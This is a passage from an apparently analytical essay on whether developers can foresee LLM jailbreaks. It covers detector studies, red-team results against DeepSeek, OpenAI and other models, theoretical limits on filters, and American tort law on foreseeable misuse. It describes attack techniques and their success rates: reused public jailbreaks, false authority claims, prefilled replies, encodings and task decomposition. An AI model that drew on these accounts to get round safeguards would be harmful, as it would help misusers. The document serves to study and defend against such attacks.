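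This comes close to directly testing whether jailbreaks fall outside the distribution of how a model processes harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried ten classes of attack on four open models, and MTK's training data included none of these attacks. Averaged over the ten classes, MTK scored a randomly chosen jailbreak as more anomalous than a randomly chosen harmless prompt between 92% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. In a separate test on Llama 2 with machine-generated attacks, MTK caught 95% of the attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters operate. It probably helped that a quarter of the harmless reference prompts were of this kind.

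MTK also did fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to evade it. On Llama 2, 17% of these attacks both succeeded and escaped detection, compared with an average of 60% for four earlier detectors, each facing an attack designed against it.

In November 2026, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues re-tested MTK in *Beyond AUROC* and got much less favourable results. They noticed that the 5% false-alarm rate came from a curated set of instructions, which are tidier than what people type into chatbots. They first set the threshold on the same curated set and ran MTK on real users' prompts. They then reset the threshold to aim for 5% false alarms on real prompts and measured how many attacks MTK still caught.

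| Model | False alarms on real prompts, threshold from curated set | Attacks caught after resetting, average of 12 families | Attacks caught in the worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 10.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 2.6% |

So real users' prompts were often unusual enough, compared with the curated set, to set off the alarm. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a product. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with the Llama 3 figures would raise about 70 alarms for each attack it caught. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the four activation-based detectors they tried caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

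The family that MTK almost entirely missed on Llama 3 uses long nonsense strings, and a simple perplexity filter caught every example of it. When the researchers added similar examples to MTK's reference bank, detection of that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection of both that family and the others. Whether a prompt counts as unusual therefore depends heavily on which examples the defender chose for comparison.

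Qian and colleagues measure something different, namely how far an attack is from other attacks. For each known method k, used against a particular model, they reduce the activations to at most 32 numbers, z, and calculate the average μₖ and the covariance Σₖ, which describes how those numbers vary together. The distance of a new prompt from the method is then

Sₖ(x) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the method's own prompts vary little. The researchers compare the result with those for held-out prompts from the same method. If few of those are as large, the new prompt probably did not come from that method. One prompt is weak evidence, so the detector averages over the last ten and raises an alarm only if they fit none of the known methods in three consecutive checks.

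It detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. These figures should have been higher if every new jailbreak were very different from earlier ones, although a miss does not prove that the new attack resembled an old one, since the test may have been too weak.

Google has put activation-based detectors into its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues found that detectors trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and fixed much of this with a new design that keeps the surrounding text from diluting a harmful passage. They also send uncertain cases, about 8% in one configuration, to a full language model for a second check. They write that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Cyber misuse is especially hard to detect because harmful requests look very similar to those from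 people who defend networks for a living, so flagging unusual prompts does not help much.

### Ordinary questions that get past refusals

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested the idea that jailbreaks are strange inputs by using the most ordinary prompts they could make. They started with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had a language model write about 1,000 related questions for each. They never told this model to evade a safeguard, and they did not use the target models' replies to improve the questions.

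OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests. On average, it gave a harmful answer to 36 of the 1,000 related questions. At least one related question got a harmful answer for 89 of the 100 requests, and at least one simple paraphrase did for 67.

By the usual measures, these questions were hardly strange. The researchers looked for the least predictable five-word stretch in each prompt and averaged its log-likelihood, where a lower number means more surprising text. The original requests scored −48 and the related questions −55, compared with −145 for one kind of attack that adds a nonsense string. As a result, defences that rely on strangeness did little against the related questions. In a test on the older GPT-3.5, a defence that removes words not found in a dictionary cut the success rate of a leading machine-made attack from 93% to 11%, but that of the related questions only from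 95% to 88%.

The 89% may be somewhat too high. Another language model judged the answers, and on a set of examples labelled by people it called 10.5% of safe replies unsafe. It also missed 23% of unsafe replies, which would lower the figure. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than those examples, but one mistake in 1,000 is enough to count a request as broken. The finding that at least ten questions worked for 68 of the requests is more reliable. Some of the successful questions were also milder than the original requests. One asks how criminals use infected computers for surveillance, which a textbook on computer security might well explain.

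It is also uncertain whether users would send such questions. Addepalli and colleagues treated the pretraining data as a stand-in for real traffic and did not compare their questions with logs of what people ask.

Even with these reservations, the study is hard to reconcile with the view that a prompt has to be bizarre to get past safety training. Strictly speaking, a question that nobody wrote to defeat a safeguard is not a jailbreak, but an attacker could send the same words. The strangeness of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the sender was attacking the model, and an even worse guide to whether the model will refuse.

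The results also suggest that a jailbreak prompt can work even when it differs only slightly from the safety-training data. The three models that resisted nearly all the original requests, including GPT-4o, had probably trained on those requests or similar ones, but they still failed on close variants. This fits the mismatched generalization account, though the gap is much narrower than the one between English and a computer encoding.

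### Chance and search

An input can be out of distribution because the world has changed since the developer collected its data, as when a chatbot launches in a new country or a new slang word spreads. It can also be out of distribution because someone searched for an input that the model handles badly. The term covers both cases, although their risks are very different.

Let f(x) be 1 if the safeguards fail on a harmful prompt x, and 0 if they hold. If such prompts arrive with probabilities p(x), the average failure rate is

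r = Σ p(x) f(x)

If the mix of prompts changes but no prompt becomes more than c times as common as it was, the new failure rate can't be higher than c × r. For example, if the safeguards failed on one harmful prompt in 10,000 during testing, and no prompt has become more than three times as common since, they will now fail on at most three in 10,000. A developer can use this bound if it knows roughly how its users are changing.

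An attacker violates the assumption behind this bound by trying prompts until one gives f(x) = 1, then sending only that prompt. The failure rate on the attacker's traffic is then 100%, however small r was, and c becomes so large that the bound is useless. This is why Boreiko and colleagues describe safety training as ensuring "average-case safety" that does not extend to someone actively trying to get around it.

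The GPT-4o results show the difference even without an attacker. A person who sent one of the related questions at random would have had less than a 4% chance of getting a harmful answer, but someone who worked through the whole list could have got one for most of the requests. A developer who reported only the first number would describe accidental failures accurately but badly understate the risk from a persistent user.

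Searching for jailbreaks also changes the distribution of live traffic. If someone finds a jailbreak and posts it online, thousands of people may send a prompt the next day that nobody had ever sent before, because it works. Nobody could predict this from last month's traffic. A prompt that is out of distribution when it is first posted can therefore be in distribution within days.

Lowering the average failure rate still helps somewhat against attackers. If fewer prompts work, the search takes longer and costs more, and monitoring has more chances to detect it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks on language models partly by how much computation they require, and the attack they studied had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations. Needing that many evaluations is a real obstacle for a petty criminal, but the obstacle is smaller if an ordinary rewording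 works one time in 28.

A failed search is also weak evidence of safety. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) constructed cases in which a successful attack was guaranteed to exist, and the best methods of the time failed to find it. Attack methods have improved a great deal since then, but a failed search can still reflect the limits of the testers' methods as well as the robustness of the model.

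### Can anyone define the training distribution?

Outsiders can't look up how probable a prompt is under the training distribution of the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the data secret. The discussion so far has treated that distribution as though anyone could consult it.

Publishing models' training data would help show whether jailbreak prompts are out of distribution, but it would not settle the question. Boreiko and colleagues used Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, code and forum posts, so anyone can check how common a pair of tokens is. Their measure is precise because it covers only token pairs, but a sentence made entirely of common pairs can still contain a request nobody has made before. Dolma is also a public substitute for the tested models' training data and may not match it.

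A training set is also a finite list of texts, whereas a distribution assigns probabilities to texts that are not on the list. Getting from the list to a distribution means deciding which texts count as similar. Requiring an exact match would exclude most harmless prompts too, but if being a question in English is enough, almost every English jailbreak is in distribution. Perplexity, activations and the categories in the invented Hindi example are all ways to decide, and they can give different results for the same prompt. For example, perplexity caught all the nonsense strings that MTK missed on Llama 3.

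A jailbreak prompt that was out of distribution for GPT-4 could be in distribution for its successors, because later models train on newer copies of the web. Their pretraining data probably includes many famous jailbreaks, along with commentary on why they worked.

A developer can still answer narrower questions by searching its own safety-training examples and test prompts, which are much smaller collections than the web. It can count the requests in Hindi typed in English letters, in a particular encoding, or with a particular kind of cover story. It can also count how often users send such requests. Those counts would be more informative to a court than the statement that a prompt was out of distribution, but for now usually only the developer can make them.

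## Can developers foresee jailbreaks as a class?

In the invented theft case, nobody at the company had seen the thief's prompt before. Whether the company could have foreseen it depends on how much detail foresight requires. A bank can't predict which customer will lose money to fraud next week, but it knows the usual methods and can be almost certain that one of them will work on somebody.

A developer can foresee a jailbreak at different levels of detail. Sometimes it can know the exact prompt, because someone has published or reported it. More often it can know a family of techniques, such as false claims of authority or requests in code, without knowing the wording. At least, it can know that some prompt will eventually succeed.

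### Prompts that are already public

In May 2026, the nonprofit testing group FAR.AI found a case in which the developer could have known the exact prompt. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), the testers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The testers then tried three attacks that required no machine learning expertise.

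| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, reused unchanged | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Permissive text placed at the start of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first of these, for DeepSeek-V3.2, had been posted on social media. It requires only the ability to type a prompt. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

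Developers could have foreseen the general type of attack that writes the start of the model's reply, because Qi and colleagues had described that weakness in 2024. They could also have foreseen the exact wording of the public jailbreak, which had already been posted. Struppek and colleagues did not establish whether anyone at DeepSeek had seen the post, but trying the previous model's public jailbreaks on a new model is one of the easiest safety tests to run.

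Struppek and colleagues stress that downloaded copies can't be patched. This is a good reason to worry about the flaw, but it doesn't excuse DeepSeek for releasing the model with it. The testers also used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company can add filters at any time.

OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests found no material regressions in Astra, which the company released that September. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying results on a benchmark of software exploits.

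Developers can also learn of exact jailbreak prompts from outside researchers, if they accept reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

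Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability explains some of this silence, because a record of known risks could help a plaintiff prove negligence. If they are right, what a developer knew is a poor guide to what it could have foreseen, since it can stay ignorant of risks by not reading the reports it receives.

### Variants of known attacks

Many jailbreaks are new only in their wording or in how they combine older ideas. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

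This suggests that a developer could use a few known examples to prepare for many unknown ones. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this with a benchmark that gives a defender a few examples of an attack and then measures how well the defence holds up. The defender automatically generates many similar attacks, which the paper calls jailbreak proliferation, and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. The best-supported version substantially reduced the success of attacks like the examples and of attacks outside their distribution, but it refused modestly more harmless requests.

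"Out of distribution" here means unlike the examples the defender saw. These experiments weaken the argument that a developer cannot prepare for a prompt outside its data, because a classifier trained on related prompts may still block it. The proliferation step was important to this result, so a developer that adds only the reported prompt to a blocklist benefits much less from the report.

Google has defended excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme by arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both may be right, since a company can often block a class quickly without removing the underlying weakness in the model.

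More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks that AI models had written to break earlier OpenAI models. The tests left out the classifiers used in the public product. The table shows how often two successive models refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
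| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older model scored low partly because the attackers had targeted models of its generation. Astra's high scores are more informative because half the prompts in each row came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused at least 94.6% of the held-out attacker's prompts in the first row (2 × 97.3 − 100) and at least 83% in the last.

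So training against some attackers also helped against one that was held out of training. This is much better than in the 2023 tests, where Claude's resistance to role play did little to protect it from other methods. The held-out attacker may still have resembled the training attackers, because OpenAI chose them all. OpenAI's separate search for new techniques also found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

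Testing for the common families of jailbreaks is becoming routine outside the laboratories too. In December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines five evaluations, one of which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Developers' customers can now look up these techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index also gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as an attacker could. Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the list of risks that accompanies the index.

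### The record of universal jailbreaks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading developers' safeguards by posing as an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. With these jailbreaks, a model answered forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

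Jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later one required a new technique and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

This compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times better. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of attacking four leading models.

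AISI found that models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money the developer puts into them. A developer can therefore foresee, and largely choose, how easy the first jailbreak will be to find.

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the seven hours its experts needed. Its testers may also have advantages that ordinary users lack. In a collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the others. But once one attacker has found a jailbreak, anyone who copies it can use it in minutes, as the DeepSeek test showed.

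AISI also warns that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could follow them.

Testers continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI's testers developed one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, although the testers could not verify the safeguards' final configuration. For the next version, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 AI chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, and AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

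GPT-6 Astra did better in tests by four private organisations, which could see where in the system each attack was blocked. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task well. The result is encouraging, but the four teams tested for a limited period, and OpenAI does not treat it as proof that no such jailbreak exists. In its system card, OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". Anthropic has also said that it expects them. Companies that publish such statements can hardly argue later that the mere existence of a jailbreak surprised them.

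### From one attempt to a hundred

Even the most recent models are vulnerable to repeated attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often jailbreak attacks succeed in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Many of the attacks Gray Swan uses in its tests come from public contests it runs in breaking AI models.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

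1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the success rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% per attempt. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.986^100, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. The table applies the same calculation to three models from November 2026. Its figures for 100 attempts were calculated rather than measured in tests.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 100 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 100 attempts |
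|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 76% | 2.9% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 90% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 99.7% | 6.2% | 99.8% |

To bring the chance of at least one successful jailbreak in 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would need to cut the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt. That is 140 times lower than Astra's rate for chemical weapons.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and this can raise or lower the true figure. It lowers the figure when someone repeats an attack that the model reliably resists. Suppose one attack in ten works 14% of the time and the other nine never work, so the average is still 1.4%. A person who picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because nine of the ten attacks never work. Someone who picks a new attack at random for each attempt still has a 76% chance.

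When p varies between attacks and a person keeps using the same one, the chance of success is 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where E is the average over attacks. This is never higher than what the simple formula gives for the average p.

The figure is higher if an attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt, and lower if OpenAI suspends the account before the hundredth attempt.

Success was uneven among participants in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. The 4,508 listed participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything. Participants sent over 1,200 messages on average. If everyone had sent that many, with an independent 2.8% chance of success each time, practically everyone would have broken a model at least once.

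Skill is one likely reason some participants succeeded and others did not, but effort could explain much of the difference. If every message had the same chance of producing a break, a person who gave up after ten would still have had none 75% of the time. The totals alone are not enough to separate skill from effort. Successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, as one would expect if people reuse what works. Break rates varied from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

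The unevenness matters much more for predicting what one person will achieve than for predicting whether anyone will succeed. When a developer has millions of users, some are skilled and some are persistent, and only a few need to be both for a jailbreak to succeed.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The arithmetic above works only if testers can measure the failure rate. But a developer may see no failures in a test of a few thousand prompts and then see some after release, when the model handles billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a small sample.

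The method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the paper's term for the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny without being zero, so a prompt can provide information even if the model behaves well every time anyone tries it. The forecast relies on the few prompts with the highest probabilities, because the average prompt provides little information about rare failures.

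An invented example shows the logic. Suppose a developer estimates these probabilities for growing samples of prompts and records the highest one in each.

| Prompts in the sample | Highest chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In this sample, the highest chance of a harmful reply to any one prompt grows tenfold each time the number of prompts does. If that continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will get a harmful reply one time in ten. The developer could predict this without knowing what the worst prompt would look like, and probably without having seen a single harmful reply.

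The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on future prompts resembling the sample. Attackers search for bad prompts, so theirs don't resemble the sample, but their success may still be partly predictable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* cites 2024 work that found that the share of a benchmark's requests that jailbreak a model grows in a regular way with the number of attempts.

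Matthias thought this kind of statistical foresight was too weak to support moral blame, but it is enough for planning. A company that expects about 50 serious failures a month can decide how many people to employ to look for them.

### Attempts to prove that some attack always works

Several researchers have looked for mathematical reasons why certain safeguards must fail. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) considers a model whose training has made bad behaviour rare but not impossible. It treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved part. A prompt can work as evidence about which part is producing the text, and the model continues the text accordingly.

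A simplified version of the argument needs only a little probability. Let α be the initial weight of the bad part, and suppose that each sentence of an attacker's prompt is r times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After k sentences, the odds in favour of the bad part are

α/(1 − α) × rᵏ

If α is one in a million and r is 3, the bad part becomes the more likely one after 13 sentences. If further training makes α another million times smaller, the attacker needs only twice as many sentences, 26. Training would have to remove the bad part entirely to rule the attack out.

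The proof assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and that the attacker can keep finding sentences that favour the bad part. It covers only the model, not defences around it such as a classifier that detects the strange build-up or a limit on prompt length.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) presents two other results, both about filters. First, a filter cannot judge the meaning of an answer if the user has got the model to write it in a form that only the user can decode. This assumes that the model can follow the encoding instructions and that the filter lets unreadable text through. Second, a user can assemble a forbidden answer from pieces that are each permissible, which is how Trajectory Labs' testers got past Fable 5.1's safeguards. This assumes that the user knows how to divide up the task and put the pieces back together.

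Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that for some models no efficient filter on prompts can work. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve and the filter does not, so the prompt looks the same to the filter as a harmless one. The proof relies on standard kinds of assumption about which puzzles are hard, and on the filter using much less computation than the model. Developers do usually want filters that use little computation, because they run them on every message. The result strengthens the case for Wei and colleagues' demand for safety-capability parity, at least for filters that have to recognise harm.

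*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a more sweeping claim, though it is weaker than it looks. The paper adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement about some forbidden prompt. A program could then search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found one, and print that prompt. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount for everything else, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it would print a prompt that the checker had proved no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore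 never prove these statements for large n, although many of them are true.

Vassilev's proof does not establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Its unprovable statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. The proof also does not require the model to answer any prompts. If it worked, it would also show that some prompts can jailbreak a chatbot that refuses every message, which is impossible.

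In June 2026, NIST nevertheless announced the result as proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is robust against all adversarial prompts. The practical claim is very probably true of useful chatbots, but AISI's test record is better evidence for it than the theorem. The announcement bears on foreseeability regardless of the proof's merits, because a federal agency publicly told developers to expect that someone will get past their guardrails.

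### How much prevention is possible

The evidence that makes jailbreaks foreseeable also limits what anyone can fairly demand of developers. If every useful model has some jailbreak, requiring developers to prevent all jailbreaks would effectively ban useful models.

The sounder theoretical results do leave developers some defenses, but these are expensive or make the model less useful. Besides blocking text that its filter cannot read, a developer can give the filter as much computing power as the model, which might double the cost of each answer. It can also accept only shorter prompts or refuse whole subjects. The theorems don't determine how far a developer should take these measures, and what is reasonable will differ between a recipe assistant and a model that can find unknown flaws in software.

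NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more time and resources than attackers have. How hard it needs to be depends on the attacker. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find, that will stop a bored teenager but not a well-funded criminal group, and once somebody posts the jailbreak, the teenager can use it too. How quickly the developer blocks a published jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long it took to find.

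AISI similarly argues that imperfect safeguards are useful because they can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and potential victims time to prepare.

The less specifically a developer can foresee a jailbreak, the less others can reasonably demand of it. Rerunning a public jailbreak from the previous model takes about 15 minutes, and it is hard to think of a good excuse for skipping it. Covering variants of a known technique takes more work, and in *Rapid Response*'s experiments it led to somewhat more refusals of harmless requests. For techniques nobody has invented, the developer can pay people to search for them, and it can watch for misuse and react quickly, but it can't promise that its safeguards will hold.

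## When does American tort law treat misuse as foreseeable?

Courts also have to decide how specifically to describe the harm that must have been foreseeable. Each added detail makes the described event less probable, so defendants tend to describe the harm in detail and injured people tend to describe it in general terms. American courts have no fixed rule for choosing between these descriptions. Because tort law is mostly state law, the same facts can lead to different results in different states.

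### Misuse as a defence

In many states, misuse defeats a claim only if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. California's standard jury instruction, CACI 1245, is a demanding version of this rule. As quoted in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, it requires the defendant to prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the defendant's possession. The defendant must also prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

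A developer could easily show that a jailbreak was misuse, but a company like OpenAI, which has publicly called jailbreaks endemic, would find it much harder to show that the jailbreak was highly extraordinary. It would probably have to argue that something else about the event was extraordinary, such as what the user did with the answer.

The wording about possession also fits a chatbot poorly. A drill has left the factory by the time anyone misuses it, but a hosted model is still running on the developer's computers when a user jailbreaks it.

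The order of proof also favours the injured person. Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* explains that the plaintiff first produces evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and the burden then shifts to the defendant to prove misuse.

Foreseeable misuse may still reduce what the defendant pays. Under Justia's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009), a jury can treat misuse as part of the plaintiff's fault if it was a substantial factor in the injury. If the damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to a plaintiff who misused the product, the plaintiff receives $700,000. In the theft case, the neighbour did nothing wrong, so the jury would divide the fault between the company and the thief.

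### When a later crime ends liability

A defendant can also argue that somebody else's later act was a superseding cause. The main limit on this argument is section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a later act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. The Supreme Court of California approved an earlier wording of the rule decades ago, and a 1977 California appeal opinion, excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, quotes the later wording.

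Suppose a locksmith carelessly fits a front door with a lock that any key will open, and a burglar walks in. The locksmith can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what makes fitting such a lock careless.

Section 449 seems to cover jailbreaks for the same reason. Developers train models to refuse, and put classifiers around them, because some users will try to get harmful help. Doing this work carelessly is dangerous because such users are likely. A user who gets past careless safeguards is like the burglar, and his crime does not relieve the developer of liability.

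Section 449 is a good answer to a developer who claims that a user's crime automatically ends the developer's responsibility. But it only removes a defence from a negligent defendant, and the plaintiff still has to prove the negligence. A developer that tested its model thoroughly, watched for abuse and quickly blocked reported jailbreaks may have taken reasonable care. If so, a negligence claim fails even though everyone knew that some jailbreak would eventually work.

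The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct careless. *In re September 11 Litigation* (S.D.N.Y., 2003), a federal trial court ruling, describes an earlier case in which petrol station staff failed to make a customer turn off his engine, and the car rolled backwards and hit someone. The station was not liable, because the duty to have engines turned off exists to prevent fires and explosions. Similarly, suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a cyberattack, and the reply also contains bad medical advice that injures him. The risk of bad medical advice had little to do with why letting the prompt through was careless.

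A court can also avoid section 449 by deciding that the defendant owed the injured person no duty of care. New York's highest court did this for gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, which the same September 11 ruling discusses. The court thought the chain from gun maker to crime was too long, because a gun usually passed through a distributor, a shop, a lawful buyer and an unlawful owner first. The chain from a chatbot's developer to the person who jailbreaks it is much shorter, since that person types the request into the developer's own system.

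Finally, the plaintiff has to show that the answer contributed to the harm. If the thief could have found the same instructions with a search engine in five minutes, the company can argue that its failure made no difference.

The hazard comes from what the model can do and who is likely to use it, so a company that sold the same model without safeguards would have ignored the same hazard entirely. The safeguards mainly help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about the hazard. Developers therefore have only a weak argument that this use of section 449 punishes companies for having safeguards because a company without any has nothing that can fail.

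### Fertiliser and cockpit doors

Two federal decisions about terrorism show how differently judges can describe a crime. In 1993, terrorists exploded a bomb made partly from fertiliser under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The centre's owner sued the companies that had allegedly made the fertiliser. In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (Roth, 1999), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that dismissed the case before any evidence was heard.

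The owner had alleged that there was ample warning that fertiliser could be used in bombs. Protesters had used it to bomb a University of Wisconsin building decades earlier, terrorists abroad had used it repeatedly, and several European countries regulated it for this reason. In 1968 an inventor had patented a cheap way to make one of the two fertilisers non-detonable, and from 1985 anyone could use the method for free.

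The court nevertheless held that the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing. Under New Jersey law, the test was what a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated from its industry's general experience, and a particular maker's knowledge of earlier bombings was irrelevant. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that scattered attacks over 30 years did not make such an incident "anything more than a remote or theoretical possibility". It also held that the bombers' acts were a superseding cause.

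The court asked whether an attack like the one in 1993 was foreseeable. If it had asked whether somebody would someday use fertiliser in a bomb, the answer would surely have been yes. But Roth also gave reasons that do not depend on foresight. The fertiliser was safe until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and the makers had no control over it after the sale. The court said that duty is a question of fairness and public policy.

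The opinion relies partly on a New York rule that a manufacturer is not liable when someone substantially alters its product and the alteration causes the injury. In the leading case, someone had removed a machine's safety guards, and it did not matter how foreseeable the removal was. A developer might compare jailbreaking to removing the guards, but retraining a downloaded model is much closer to that than only typing a prompt.

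Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the result but warned that it rested on "a slender and temporal reed". More attacks and more unused safeguards might eventually create a duty that did not exist in 1993.

The test of industry experience probably hurts AI developers more than it helped the fertiliser makers. Fertiliser bombs were rare in the United States, but jailbreaks are common in public contests and official tests. A developer could still argue that the resulting harm, such as a chemical attack planned with a chatbot, remains a remote possibility because it has so little precedent.

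Four years after the fertiliser ruling, in *September 11 Litigation*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let claims over the attacks of September 11, 2001 go forward against airlines, airport security companies, the owners of the World Trade Center and Boeing. The defendants pointed out that no terrorist had previously flown a hijacked airliner into a building. Hellerstein did not require the exact manner of the harm to be foreseeable. He described the risk to people on the ground more broadly, as the danger that a hijacked plane would crash. On that description the attacks were foreseeable, because hijackings had happened many times and a struggle for the controls could easily bring a plane down.

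Hellerstein distinguished the fertiliser cases mainly by how much control the defendants had. Fertiliser makers could not choose who bought their product or what the buyers mixed it with, but the airlines and their security contractors decided who and what came aboard, and they screened passengers because of hijackers. A company that runs its own chatbot is closer to an airline, since it can check requests as they arrive and close accounts, while one that publishes its model's weights is closer to a fertiliser maker once people have downloaded them.

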